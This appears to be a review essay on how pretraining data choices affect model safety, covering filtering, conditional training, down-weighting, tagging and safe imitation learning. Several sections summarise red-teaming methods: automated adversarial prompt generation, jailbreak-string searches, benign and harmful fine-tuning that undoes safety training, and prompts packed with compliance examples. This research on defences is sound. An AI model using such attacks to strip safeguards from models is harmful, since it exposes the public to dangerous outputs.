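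Conditional training did best overall. It cut the mean toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was a strong second on toxicity and personal information, and it beat conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but barely reduced personal information or style violations. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on plain training.

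The researchers measured general ability mainly by how close each model's output distribution was to that of a much larger model, GPT-3 for text and Codex for code. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Conditional training came closest to the larger model on toxicity, and on all three tasks no other method beat it on both general ability and reducing unwanted content.

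They also fine-tuned the text models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. These are the average scores:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so plain pretraining added about 19 points. Filtering lost only about one of those points, even though the toxicity filter was very strict. It removed any document whose sentences had an average toxicity probability above 0.00078, so a page could fail even if the classifier rated its average sentence 99.9% likely to be harmless.

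The same threshold probably explains why unlikelihood training reduced capability so much on the toxicity task. The model learned to avoid every word in any sentence scoring above 0.00078 for toxicity, and most of those sentences must have been harmless. The model also did very badly at guessing the last word of a passage, a test on which conditional training slightly beat plain training.

### Is distance from GPT-3 a cost?

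The large penalty for filtering may not reflect an equally large loss of capability. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, distance from GPT-3, favors models trained the way GPT-3 was, and that a model can move away from GPT-3 without getting worse at anything useful.

The personal information detector, for example, counted the names of people, places and organizations as well as email addresses and social security numbers. The filter removed documents that averaged more than about one such item per 3,500 characters, which would exclude nearly every news story and history article. A model trained on what remained would write very differently from GPT-3 even if it understood language just as well. It would presumably also know less about the world, a loss of capability that GLUE mostly doesn't test.

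Filtering looked the most harmful to coding ability when measured by distance from Codex, but it did the least harm on HumanEval, which tests that ability directly. HumanEval runs a model's solutions to programming problems against test cases. Every alternative to plain training lowered the scores, except that the filtered model matched the plain one when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

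One likely reason is that programmers who follow the style guide also tend to write better code in other ways, so the filter selected for quality. Conditional training may also have been at a disadvantage because the model saw a marker before about 99% of lines in training, but in the HumanEval test the researchers gave it one good marker at the start and blocked the rest.

Unlikelihood training had the lowest HumanEval scores. For code, the researchers had reduced its penalty to a hundredth of normal strength, so the model mostly skipped lines with violations and never practiced writing them, while the filtered model trained on complete files. If this explains the low scores, removing small pieces isn't always less harmful to capability than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that it was less harmful for medical text, but a missing line of code can matter more than a missing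 medical term.

### Were the weights too flat?

The poor results for weighting are the main experimental evidence against it in language models. But Korbak and colleagues used very mild weights. According to their appendix, β in the formula exp(R/β) was 1 for toxicity and 10 for the other two tasks, where R is minus the number of items or violations per character. For typical bad examples, that gives the following weights relative to clean text:

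| Task | β | Bad example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 | A certainly toxic sentence | 0.37 |
| Personal information | 10 | One name in a 50-character sentence | 0.998 |
| Code style | 10 | One violation in a 20-character line | 0.995 |

On personal information and code, reward weighting was plain training in all but name. It could hardly have reduced the bad content.

The toxicity weights had some effect, but too little to match conditional training. Suppose toxicity is all or nothing and 1.41% of the plain model's samples are toxic. A weight of 0.37 would reduce that to about 0.5% in a lookup table. Even a perfectly trained weighted model would therefore have been almost five times as toxic as the model with conditional training, which got to 0.11%.

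The weighted models' loss of ability on toxicity probably came from their batch size rather than the weighting. Both trained in batches of 1,024, while all the other methods used batches of 64. A network updates once per batch, so the weighted models had a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. The reward-weighted model lost three-quarters of the benefit of pretraining, which is hard to explain by weights that only range from 0.37 to 1. On personal information, where both weighted models used batches of 64, the large losses disappeared.

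Filtering's loss of about one point could easily be chance. In that second experiment, the reward-weighted model for personal information was nearly a rerun of plain training, with the same batch size and learning rate, yet it scored two points lower on GLUE.

The researchers chose all of these settings by tuning and published results only for the ones they chose, so they may have tried sharper weights and found them worse. A fair test would use the same batch size for every method and include a β of around 0.1 for toxicity, although that is already close to filtering. The study shows that mild down-weighting has little effect, but leaves open whether down-weighting damages a model.

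### Prompts designed to bring out bad text

Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to write prompts meant to provoke bad text from each model. Starting from a small pool of prompts, they gave InstructGPT four at a time as examples and had it write 20 similar ones. The prompts that had worked best were the most likely to be used as examples for the next batch. They ran this for ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model.

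Conditional training and filtering held up best overall. After ten rounds, the conditional models' responses were up to ten times less toxic, or contained up to ten times less personal information, than the plain models'. Unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity by a wide margin, but the least robust on personal information. The unlikelihood model that did so well on toxicity had also become very bad at guessing the last word of a passage, so a developer would lose a lot of capability to gain that robustness.

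Against the most effective single prompts, the conditional model did better than the plain model on toxicity but worse on personal information. The most effective prompts against the plain model were strings of swearing, which produced an average toxicity of 0.96. The most effective prompt against the conditional model reached only 0.16. On personal information, a list of email addresses made the conditional model produce about one piece every 17 characters, while the most effective prompt against the plain model produced one every 28.

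None of the methods stopped the attack. For every one of them, scores were still rising after ten rounds.

Conditional training also worked less well when it started later. The researchers took plain models partway through pretraining and switched them to conditional training for the rest. On personal information, a model switched halfway through scored 0.0018, against 0.0013 for one trained conditionally from the start. Under attack, the model trained conditionally from the start took ten rounds to get as bad as a model switched late was after one.

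### Partial repeats at larger scale

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with larger models. Wang and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters but tested only masking and unlikelihood.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating this experiment at a larger scale, training models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and compared training on all the pages with training on only those that scored 0. They also tried adding rewritten versions of the harmful pages and tagging harmful text, but they didn't test down-weighting or unlikelihood training.

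Rewriting harmful pages is an attempt to avoid the loss of capability that can come from removing them. In one example, the original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. The rewritten page keeps that history in a form that a model can safely imitate, a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why people did it.

Maini and colleagues report that models trained with their additions did about as well on nine tests of reasoning, facts and math as the model trained on everything. They warn that training on only the safest pages risks a serious loss of factual knowledge. That fits Korbak and colleagues' argument against filtering, but this filter is very strict. It removes even pages with a score of 1, which are only slightly harmful, and few developers would delete all of those.

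### Skilled drivers and careful drivers

In robotics, Seo and colleagues start from a different kind of mixed data. A company may have recordings of some drivers who are careful but slow and others who are fast but take risks. It wants a policy that drives as fast as possible without taking those risks, but it has few or no labeled recordings of driving that is both fast and safe.

The tests covered 38 simulated tasks, nine of which involved driving. For each task, every method received ten safe recordings, ten high-scoring recordings that might be unsafe, and a large unlabeled set. The recordings came from policies trained by other algorithms, not from people. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost stayed within a fixed limit.

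| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Tasks with the best safe return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high-scoring recordings | 5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Filtered cloning | 19 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Filtered for both safety and skill | 3 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Discriminator weighting (DWBC) | 7 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Matching the safe data, using safe recordings only | 32 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Matching the safe data, using all recordings | 12 | 5 | 0.56 |
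| Staying where the safe data goes (DexDICE) | 31 | 19 | 0.45 |

Return is a score for how well a policy does the task, and ties for the best safe return count for every method involved.

Filtered cloning keeps the steps that resemble the safe recordings and imitates all of them equally. It stayed within the limit on half the tasks but had the lowest return in the table. This is partly because the filter checks only whether a step looks safe, so it keeps a lot of clumsy behavior.

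Adding a second filter for skill made the policy much better at the tasks but much less safe. The researchers had set the safety filter to keep about 99% of the steps in the safe recordings, so it also let through many unsafe steps that looked similar. The second filter then selected the steps typical of high scorers, who were mostly unsafe. A safety filter that misses harmful examples can do more damage when a developer follows it with a filter for quality.

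We can learn little about weighting by safety from the result for discriminator weighting, because this version of DWBC gave high weights to steps that resembled the high-scoring recordings, whether or not they were safe. The policy was about as skilled and as unsafe as one that cloned those recordings directly. In a separate comparison, SafeDICE, which does use labeled unsafe recordings, broke the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks.

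### Where a policy may go and how often

The last three rows of the table differ in what they take from the safe recordings. Let d_P be how often the high-scoring drivers take each action in each situation, d_S the same for the safe drivers, and d the same for the new policy. Matching looks for the policy that minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_P) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_S)$$

where α is the strength of the pull toward the safe drivers. DexDICE drops the second term. It minimizes the first term alone, on the condition that d is zero wherever d_S is zero. Researchers call this a support constraint, because the support of a distribution is the set of things that have any probability at all.

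For a single decision, both problems have simple solutions. Matching gives

$$d \propto \left(d_P\, d_S^{\,\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}$$

while the support constraint just deletes whatever the safe drivers never do and rescales what is left of d_P. Suppose drivers choose between three speeds on a road with a limit of 30 mph:

| Speed | High-scoring drivers | Safe drivers | Matching, α = 1 | Support constraint |
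|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10% | 90% | 59% | 18% |
| 30 mph | 45% | 10% | 41% | 82% |
| 45 mph | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither policy speeds, but the matching policy drives at 20 mph most of the time because the safe drivers usually do. The support-constrained policy can drive at 30 because safe drivers sometimes do. It learns what is allowed from the safe drivers and everything else from the faster drivers.

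Seo and colleagues checked this on a small grid world where they could compute exact solutions. When the safe demonstrator was bad at the task, the matching policy got worse too, but the policy with the support constraint kept a high return.

The results on the 38 tasks are harder to interpret. The matching method that was safe on 32 tasks trained only on the safe recordings, so its low return may be partly due to having only ten recordings to learn from. The version trained on all the recordings had a higher return than DexDICE but was safe on only 12 tasks. On the nine driving tasks, the safe-only version stayed within the limit every time and DexDICE did so seven times. Each had the best safe return on five.

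DexDICE uses both filtering and weighting, so the support constraint also doesn't show which is better. Its filter is a classifier that identifies which steps lie inside the safe region. The policy then learns by weighted behavior cloning, which multiplies a step's weight by e^λ if the step is inside the region. Training adjusts λ, which started at 5 in the robot trial below, so steps inside the region began with about 148 times the weight they would otherwise have had. Filtered cloning used the same estimate of the region, but DexDICE also favors skilled steps and takes into account where each step leads. Those additions raised the number of safe tasks from 19 to 31 and doubled the average return.

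Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that never leaves the estimated region will very probably never do anything unsafe. The conditions include that the safe recordings are really safe and that the classifier is accurate enough. Weighted cloning leaves some probability on every action, so the trained policies can leave the region and the proof doesn't cover them. In six tasks, about 15% of their actions fell outside the region. The researchers then added a program that nudges each action back toward the region before the robot carries it out. This cut the share to 0.9% and lowered the average return by about 4%, from 0.650 to 0.623.

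### A robot trained on joystick runs

The same group tested a wheeled robot that had to drive to a goal past two obstacles. This time the data came from a person, who recorded 114 runs with a joystick. Ten were fast and possibly unsafe, ten were slow and careful, and the other 94 served as unlabeled data. The researchers then ran each trained policy ten times:

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time when successful | Share of time too close to an obstacle |
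|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Filtered cloning | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| Matching the safe data, using all recordings | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

Keeping only the ten careful runs more than doubled the driving time. The robot still wasn't safe, because ten runs are too few to teach a policy what to do when it drifts off course. Filtered cloning had more data and was fast, but it hit obstacles and spent the most time too close to them.

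DexDICE succeeded in all ten of its trials, but the test involved only one operator and one arena, with ten trials per method. A policy that fails one run in five would still complete ten in a row about 11% of the time, so the difference between 10 and 8 successes could be luck. The difference in driving time, 36.0 versus 16.9 seconds, is much too large to be luck.

### When removal is expensive

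Removing harmful data reduces a model's capability only slightly when plenty of good data remains, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their word list and Rathi and Radford found with their token filter.

Removal can even improve capability when the unwanted examples are also low quality. The Python style filter may have helped for this reason, and an abuse filter that also removes a lot of badly written text could too.

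The loss of capability from filtering grows quickly as data becomes scarcer. A developer with ten careful runs has only those ten to train on after deleting the rest, and the Atari experiments showed a similar loss. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem for web text, where removing toxic pages makes the data less varied and can limit what the model learns.

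Filtering also greatly reduces capability when the same examples contain both harm and skill. A driver fast enough to be worth imitating may also take unsafe shortcuts, and a page about software vulnerabilities may also teach a model how software works. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the filter removes the skill along with the harm from the new data too.

In the recordings that Seo and colleagues used, only 3% of the high-scoring ones were also safe on one task, compared with 52% on two others. On the first task, which involves circling near a boundary, filtered cloning failed completely, with a negative return and a cost five times the limit. On one of the 52% tasks, which involves driving a simulated car along a track, filtered cloning stayed within the limit and scored 0.99, slightly better than cloning the high-scoring recordings.

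But on the other task with 52%, a driving task, filtered cloning scored 0.05, while cloning the high-scoring recordings scored 0.94. The filter kept the policy within the safety limit but let through so much poor driving that the policy learned very little. A developer therefore has to check both how many skilled examples a filter removes and how many unskilled ones it leaves.

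## Whether a model must see harm to recognize and avoid it

Advocates of filtering argue that it makes a model safer because the model can't reveal what it never learned. Maini and colleagues argue that it can make a model less safe, because a model trained without examples of threats or scams hasn't learned how to respond to them and may play along when a user brings one up.

Recognizing harm and avoiding it are separate abilities, and a filter can weaken one while improving the other. Researchers test recognition by checking whether a model, or a simple classifier applied to its internal activity, can distinguish harmful text from harmless text. They test avoidance by measuring how toxic the model's continuations of given openings are, or how often it complies with harmful requests (the attack success rate).

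### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

An early test came from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored every document in C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API, a classifier that rates how likely a text is to be toxic. They removed everything above a threshold and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest, repeating this for five thresholds. For one more model they did the reverse and removed the least toxic pages. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on everything:

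| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic output by a third and the ability to identify toxicity by less than 2%, but these figures may make filtering look better than it is. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing recognition, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. They also graded the output with Perspective API, which may favor a filter built on the same classifier.

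At the strictest threshold, most of the loss in recognition came from DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on one part of it fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Exposure to toxic text may therefore matter most for recognizing deliberately disguised abuse.

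The losses in question answering are harder to interpret because, as Longpre and colleagues warn, the filtered models had less text to learn from. Their other experiments suggest that having less text doesn't fully explain the losses. When they removed the lowest-quality pages instead and kept 73% of the text, question answering improved by 1.2%, whereas the toxicity filter that kept 76% made it 2.0% worse. They also found that highly toxic documents tended to be longer and of higher quality than the rest, so a toxicity filter also removes some good writing.

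They concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output afterward. That leaves open whether those methods work better on a model that has seen more abuse.

### Why rare concepts overlap with others

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues that a model does need to see harm to recognize and avoid it, because of how networks store concepts. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point along the toxicity direction makes the model's next words more toxic.

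A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other and some have to overlap. The researchers measure this with a quantity they call entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,|v_i \cdot v_j|$$

This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

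Suppose a network has to fit three concepts into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, with 60 degrees between their lines, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If it instead puts the first at 0 degrees and the other two at 80 and 100 degrees, the first concept's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94.

Training minimizes the average error over all the data. Confusing two rare concepts adds very little to that average, so training does little to separate them. This is a plausible reason why a concept that a filter has made rare ends up sharing its direction with something else.

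Entanglement matters when a developer later tries to suppress a concept. If toxicity and some other concept have an entanglement of 0.94, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.94 units along the other concept's direction. The developer must then choose between a weak push that leaves the model toxic and a strong push that damages something else.

The researchers first checked this on a toy network with only four dimensions. They trained it on artificial sequences from three random generators, which gave it 12 features to represent. Even the best arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an entanglement of about 0.43:

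$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

The network's actual average was about 0.8. When one generator supplied less data than the others, its features were more entangled than average, and the gap shrank as the researchers added more of its data.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

They then trained a series of models with 1 billion parameters on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text was C4 with its toxic pages filtered out, and the toxic text was posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the clean text fixed at about 20 billion tokens and varied the amount of 4chan text from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

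Models trained on more 4chan text recognized toxicity better. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a small component that moves information between words. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one. But the 4chan model also had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

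Steering here means pushing the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers tried three strengths and measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on continuations of two sets of prompts. They also measured how well the model still predicted ordinary web text, where a lower loss is better:

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
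|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its toxicity on ToxiGen by 33 points, but lowered the clean model's by only 5. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions worsened much less.

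The advantage nearly disappears on the other set of prompts. Medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar prediction loss (2.85 and 2.88) and similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3). This is possibly because the researchers also used ToxiGen to find the heads that respond to toxicity, so steering may work best on text like ToxiGen's.

Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. The researchers expect the best share to depend on the model and the data.

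The benefits were smaller with more common methods. An instruction to be respectful lowered ToxiGen toxicity to 29.1 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text and 32.1 for the clean one. After ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, produced a larger gap, with scores of 27.5 and 38.9. This fits the explanation based on recognition, since DPO and steering both use the difference between good and bad text, while ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only good text.

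The researchers also used an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the toxic model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% for both models.

I would want one more control before crediting the toxicity with the benefit. Besides being abusive, 4chan posts are more conversational than cleaned web pages and use more slang. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum instead would show how much of the benefit comes from the abuse. The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

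The clean model still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, even though it had trained almost entirely on text without abuse. The prompts lead toward insults, and a model can put an insult together from ordinary words. Removing toxic pages lowers a model's toxicity but doesn't make it unable to produce toxic text, whereas removing medical text left Rathi and Radford's models unable to pass medical exams.

### Rewriting the harmful pages

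Maini and colleagues also want the model to learn about harm, but they don't want to feed it 4chan. They took each page's harm score, from 0 to 5, from whichever of two classifiers rated it higher, so that their system errs toward calling pages harmful. What happened next depended on the score:

- They kept pages with a score of 0 as they were.
- A language model rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, keeping the facts and explaining what was harmful about them.
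- For pages with scores of 4 and 5, a language model wrote conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why. It then turned these into articles about the moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

They also tried tagging. In this version, a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" appears at random points throughout harmful passages, making up about 5% of their length, and never appears in safe ones. Unlike conditional training, this method has only a bad marker, and the developer uses the model's own prediction of that marker as a warning. The decoding method, SafeBeam, works like this:

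1. The model extends several candidate answers by one token, in several ways each.
2. For each extended candidate, the program checks how likely the model thinks it is that the harm marker comes next.
3. The program discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability of the marker.
4. From the rest, it keeps the few that the model considers most likely overall, and repeats the process.

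After pretraining, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned all of their 1.7-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and attack success fell to nearly zero for every model. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems. This is benign fine-tuning, since nothing in the math problems is harmful, but it undid much of the safety training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
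|---|---|
| All pages, unedited | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education brought the smallest gain of the three data additions, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten pages and 8.5 for the refusals, although they write that it brought the largest. The order of the additions may matter, though, because whatever is added last has less left to improve.

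The last row changes both the training data and how the model picks its words, so it doesn't show how much the tags would achieve without SafeBeam.

The researchers also tested adding the tags later, during fine-tuning. Attack success was then about 30%, compared with 8.4% when the tags were added in pretraining. But the model tagged in fine-tuning had gone through standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages and refusals, so this comparison exaggerates the importance of early tags. It is fairer to compare each model with the same model without tags. By that measure, early tags still help more, but by a smaller margin. Tags in fine-tuning lowered attack success by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while tags in pretraining lowered it by more than half, from 20.0% to 8.4%.

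### Did removing the harmful pages make the model less safe?

The second row of the table is the main evidence that filtering can make a model more vulnerable to attacks. Attack success rose from 38.8% to 43.8% when the model trained only on the safest pages. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them.

The safe pages are also a smaller and less varied set, but benchmark scores suggest that this did not make the model worse in general. The model trained on safe pages averaged 42.7% on nine tests of general ability, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on everything. On trivia questions they scored 34.6% and 35.2%. These figures also give little support to the researchers' warning about lost facts.

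Benchmarks like these might miss the kind of variety that matters. A filter this strict probably removes a lot of crime reporting, arguments and fiction about bad people, much of which isn't harmful. To test whether losing that variety makes attacks more successful, someone could remove an equally large and narrow set of harmless pages, such as everything about sports, and see whether attack success rises by a similar amount. The five-point change is also small enough that a second pretraining run might reverse it.

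Maini and colleagues measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, not how much its answers would help a criminal, so a filtered model can comply more often and still be less dangerous. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models blamed botulism partly on bullying. If a model like that agreed to explain how to make a toxin, its answer would count as a successful attack, even though the instructions would be useless.

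The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger than the rise, but it doesn't show that the model needed to see harm. The refusals and moral lessons are examples of good behavior, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples works far better than removing bad ones. The missing experiment would train a model on the unedited harmful pages together with the refusals and moral lessons. If that model did as well as the one trained with rewritten pages, the unedited pages would be doing no damage and developers could skip the rewriting. If it did worse, developers would have a good reason to remove or rewrite them.

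The added text still mentions harm, since every refusal begins with a harmful request and every rewritten page describes something bad. These results are therefore compatible with the idea that a model must learn that harm exists, but they give no reason to think it must also be trained to imitate harm.

### When to introduce the rewritten pages

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Some models got this material from the start, some got it after 20% or 60% of training, and some never got it and trained only on safe pages.

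Before fine-tuning and with ordinary decoding, the models trained only on safe pages were the least safe. The safest models began with safe pages and got the added material after 20% or 60% of training. After fine-tuning on math, adding that material about 20% of the way through training worked best. With SafeBeam, it was generally better to include everything, even the tagged pages, from the beginning.

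The poor result for safe pages, which Sam and colleagues present as further support for the earlier finding, supports only part of it. The experiment shows that adding instructive material to safe pages helps, which the first study had already found. It can't show whether removing harmful pages makes a model less safe than leaving them in, because none of the four schedules was pretraining on all the pages without edits or tags.

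The timing results are more informative. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gets the material later also gets less of it, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But the models that started at 20% or 60% were safer in several tests than those that started immediately, even though they saw fewer refusals, so the number of good examples can't fully explain the results. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can learn much from lessons about harm, though they haven't tested this.

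They also tested recognition by training a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe web pages using each model's internal activity. It worked best on models trained with the tags from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly. This suggests that labels can provide some of the benefit that large amounts of toxic text provided in the 4chan experiments.

Models trained only on safe pages scored 6.0% on trivia questions, while those trained with the added material from the start scored 12.7%. This gap looks like the loss of facts that was described as a risk in the first study but not found there. However, the scores aren't comparable across the two studies, since similar models scored above 33% on the same test in the first. The rewritten pages may also have helped by adding more facts, so this comparison is again little evidence of how useful the harmful pages themselves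 were.

### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues use the distinction between knowledge and conduct from the first section to explain why filtering worked well for them but seemed to backfire for others. They argue that a model may need to understand harmful conduct to avoid it, but that this doesn't apply to harmful knowledge.

They tested the claim about conduct on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, both fine-tuned to follow instructions. They attacked each model in several ways and graded its answers to 250 harmful requests. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was substantially more vulnerable when they filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

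This result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending it to large ones. The grading also mixed two things they wanted to separate, whether the model tried to comply and how correct and specific its answer was, so a lack of knowledge could have lowered the filtered model's scores.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. The evidence that filtering works against knowledge is fairly strong, since two groups filtered different subjects in different ways and both got large effects. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model can still learn to refuse questions about the subject that was filtered out.

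Filtering often improves a model's conduct, so the hypothesis that a model must see harm to avoid it is too simple as it stands. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic output, and filtering also improved conduct in experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues.

Those studies mostly measured what a model does when it continues a text or picks from a list, whereas the studies in which filtering failed measured whether a model would comply with a harmful request. This difference probably explains much of the conflict. Abuse is a way of writing, and a model that rarely sees it will rarely produce it unprompted. But agreeing to write a phishing email is much the same behavior as agreeing to write a birthday invitation. A model learns to comply from harmless requests, so filtering out harmful text can't remove that behavior. The model needs examples of when to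 stop, which the refusals supply. If so, fine-tuning on math would weaken safety because it gives the model thousands more examples of doing as asked.

If this account is right, filters should also help less when the prompt itself pushes toward harm, and Longpre and colleagues' results support this. With their strictest filter, the toxicity score fell by 53% on harmless prompts, from 41.8 to 19.8, but by only 35% on toxic prompts, from 84.6 to 55.0.

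Skills such as hacking fit neither category well, which may be why Moonshot's filter had only a modest effect. To predict whether a filter will work, a developer can therefore estimate how much of the harm depends on facts the model could get only from the removed pages.

### What a driver has to have seen

A driving policy receives no requests, so its bad habits are more like a language model's abusive output than its compliance with harmful requests. If fewer drivers in the logs run red lights, the policy will run fewer red lights. Judging by Hoang and colleagues' robot experiments, whether labeled examples of bad driving also help seems to depend on how much good driving the policy has to learn from.

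A driving policy needs training examples of other people driving badly. A car that enters a junction on green needs to brake when someone else runs a red light, and the policy can learn this only from recordings in which it happens. A filter that deletes every clip containing a violation would remove these recordings, including the good reactions of careful drivers. The developer has to judge each clip by the behavior of the driver the policy will imitate, and keep the mistakes of other drivers in the data.

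## Whether the protection survives attack and further training

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it still works after someone trains the released model further, whether they are trying to make it dangerous or training it on something harmless, like the math problems Maini and colleagues used.

Filtering has an advantage against attack and further training because it aims to leave nothing harmful in the weights to recover. Down-weighting and labeling leave the behavior in the model, so an attacker would only have to strengthen it or switch it on.

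### How Deep Ignorance filtered biology

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, is based on this argument. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and tried to prevent them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this step immediately. The rest could go to a classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labeled examples, that distinguished documents about dangerous biology from those that only used some of the same words. Because so few documents reached the classifier, it added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

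The strictest filter removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage to keep some of the flagged documents, so only 5.0% of documents in that stage were removed.

The result was hard to measure because the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues also used, can often be answered without knowing biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50%. They therefore made two harder sets of questions. The first keeps the 868 questions that other language models could not answer from the options alone. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer without seeing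 the others.

On the first set, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but the drop was smaller than on the second set, where they did no better than chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 305 million tokens. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards of this kind.

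The difference was even clearer after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not increase.

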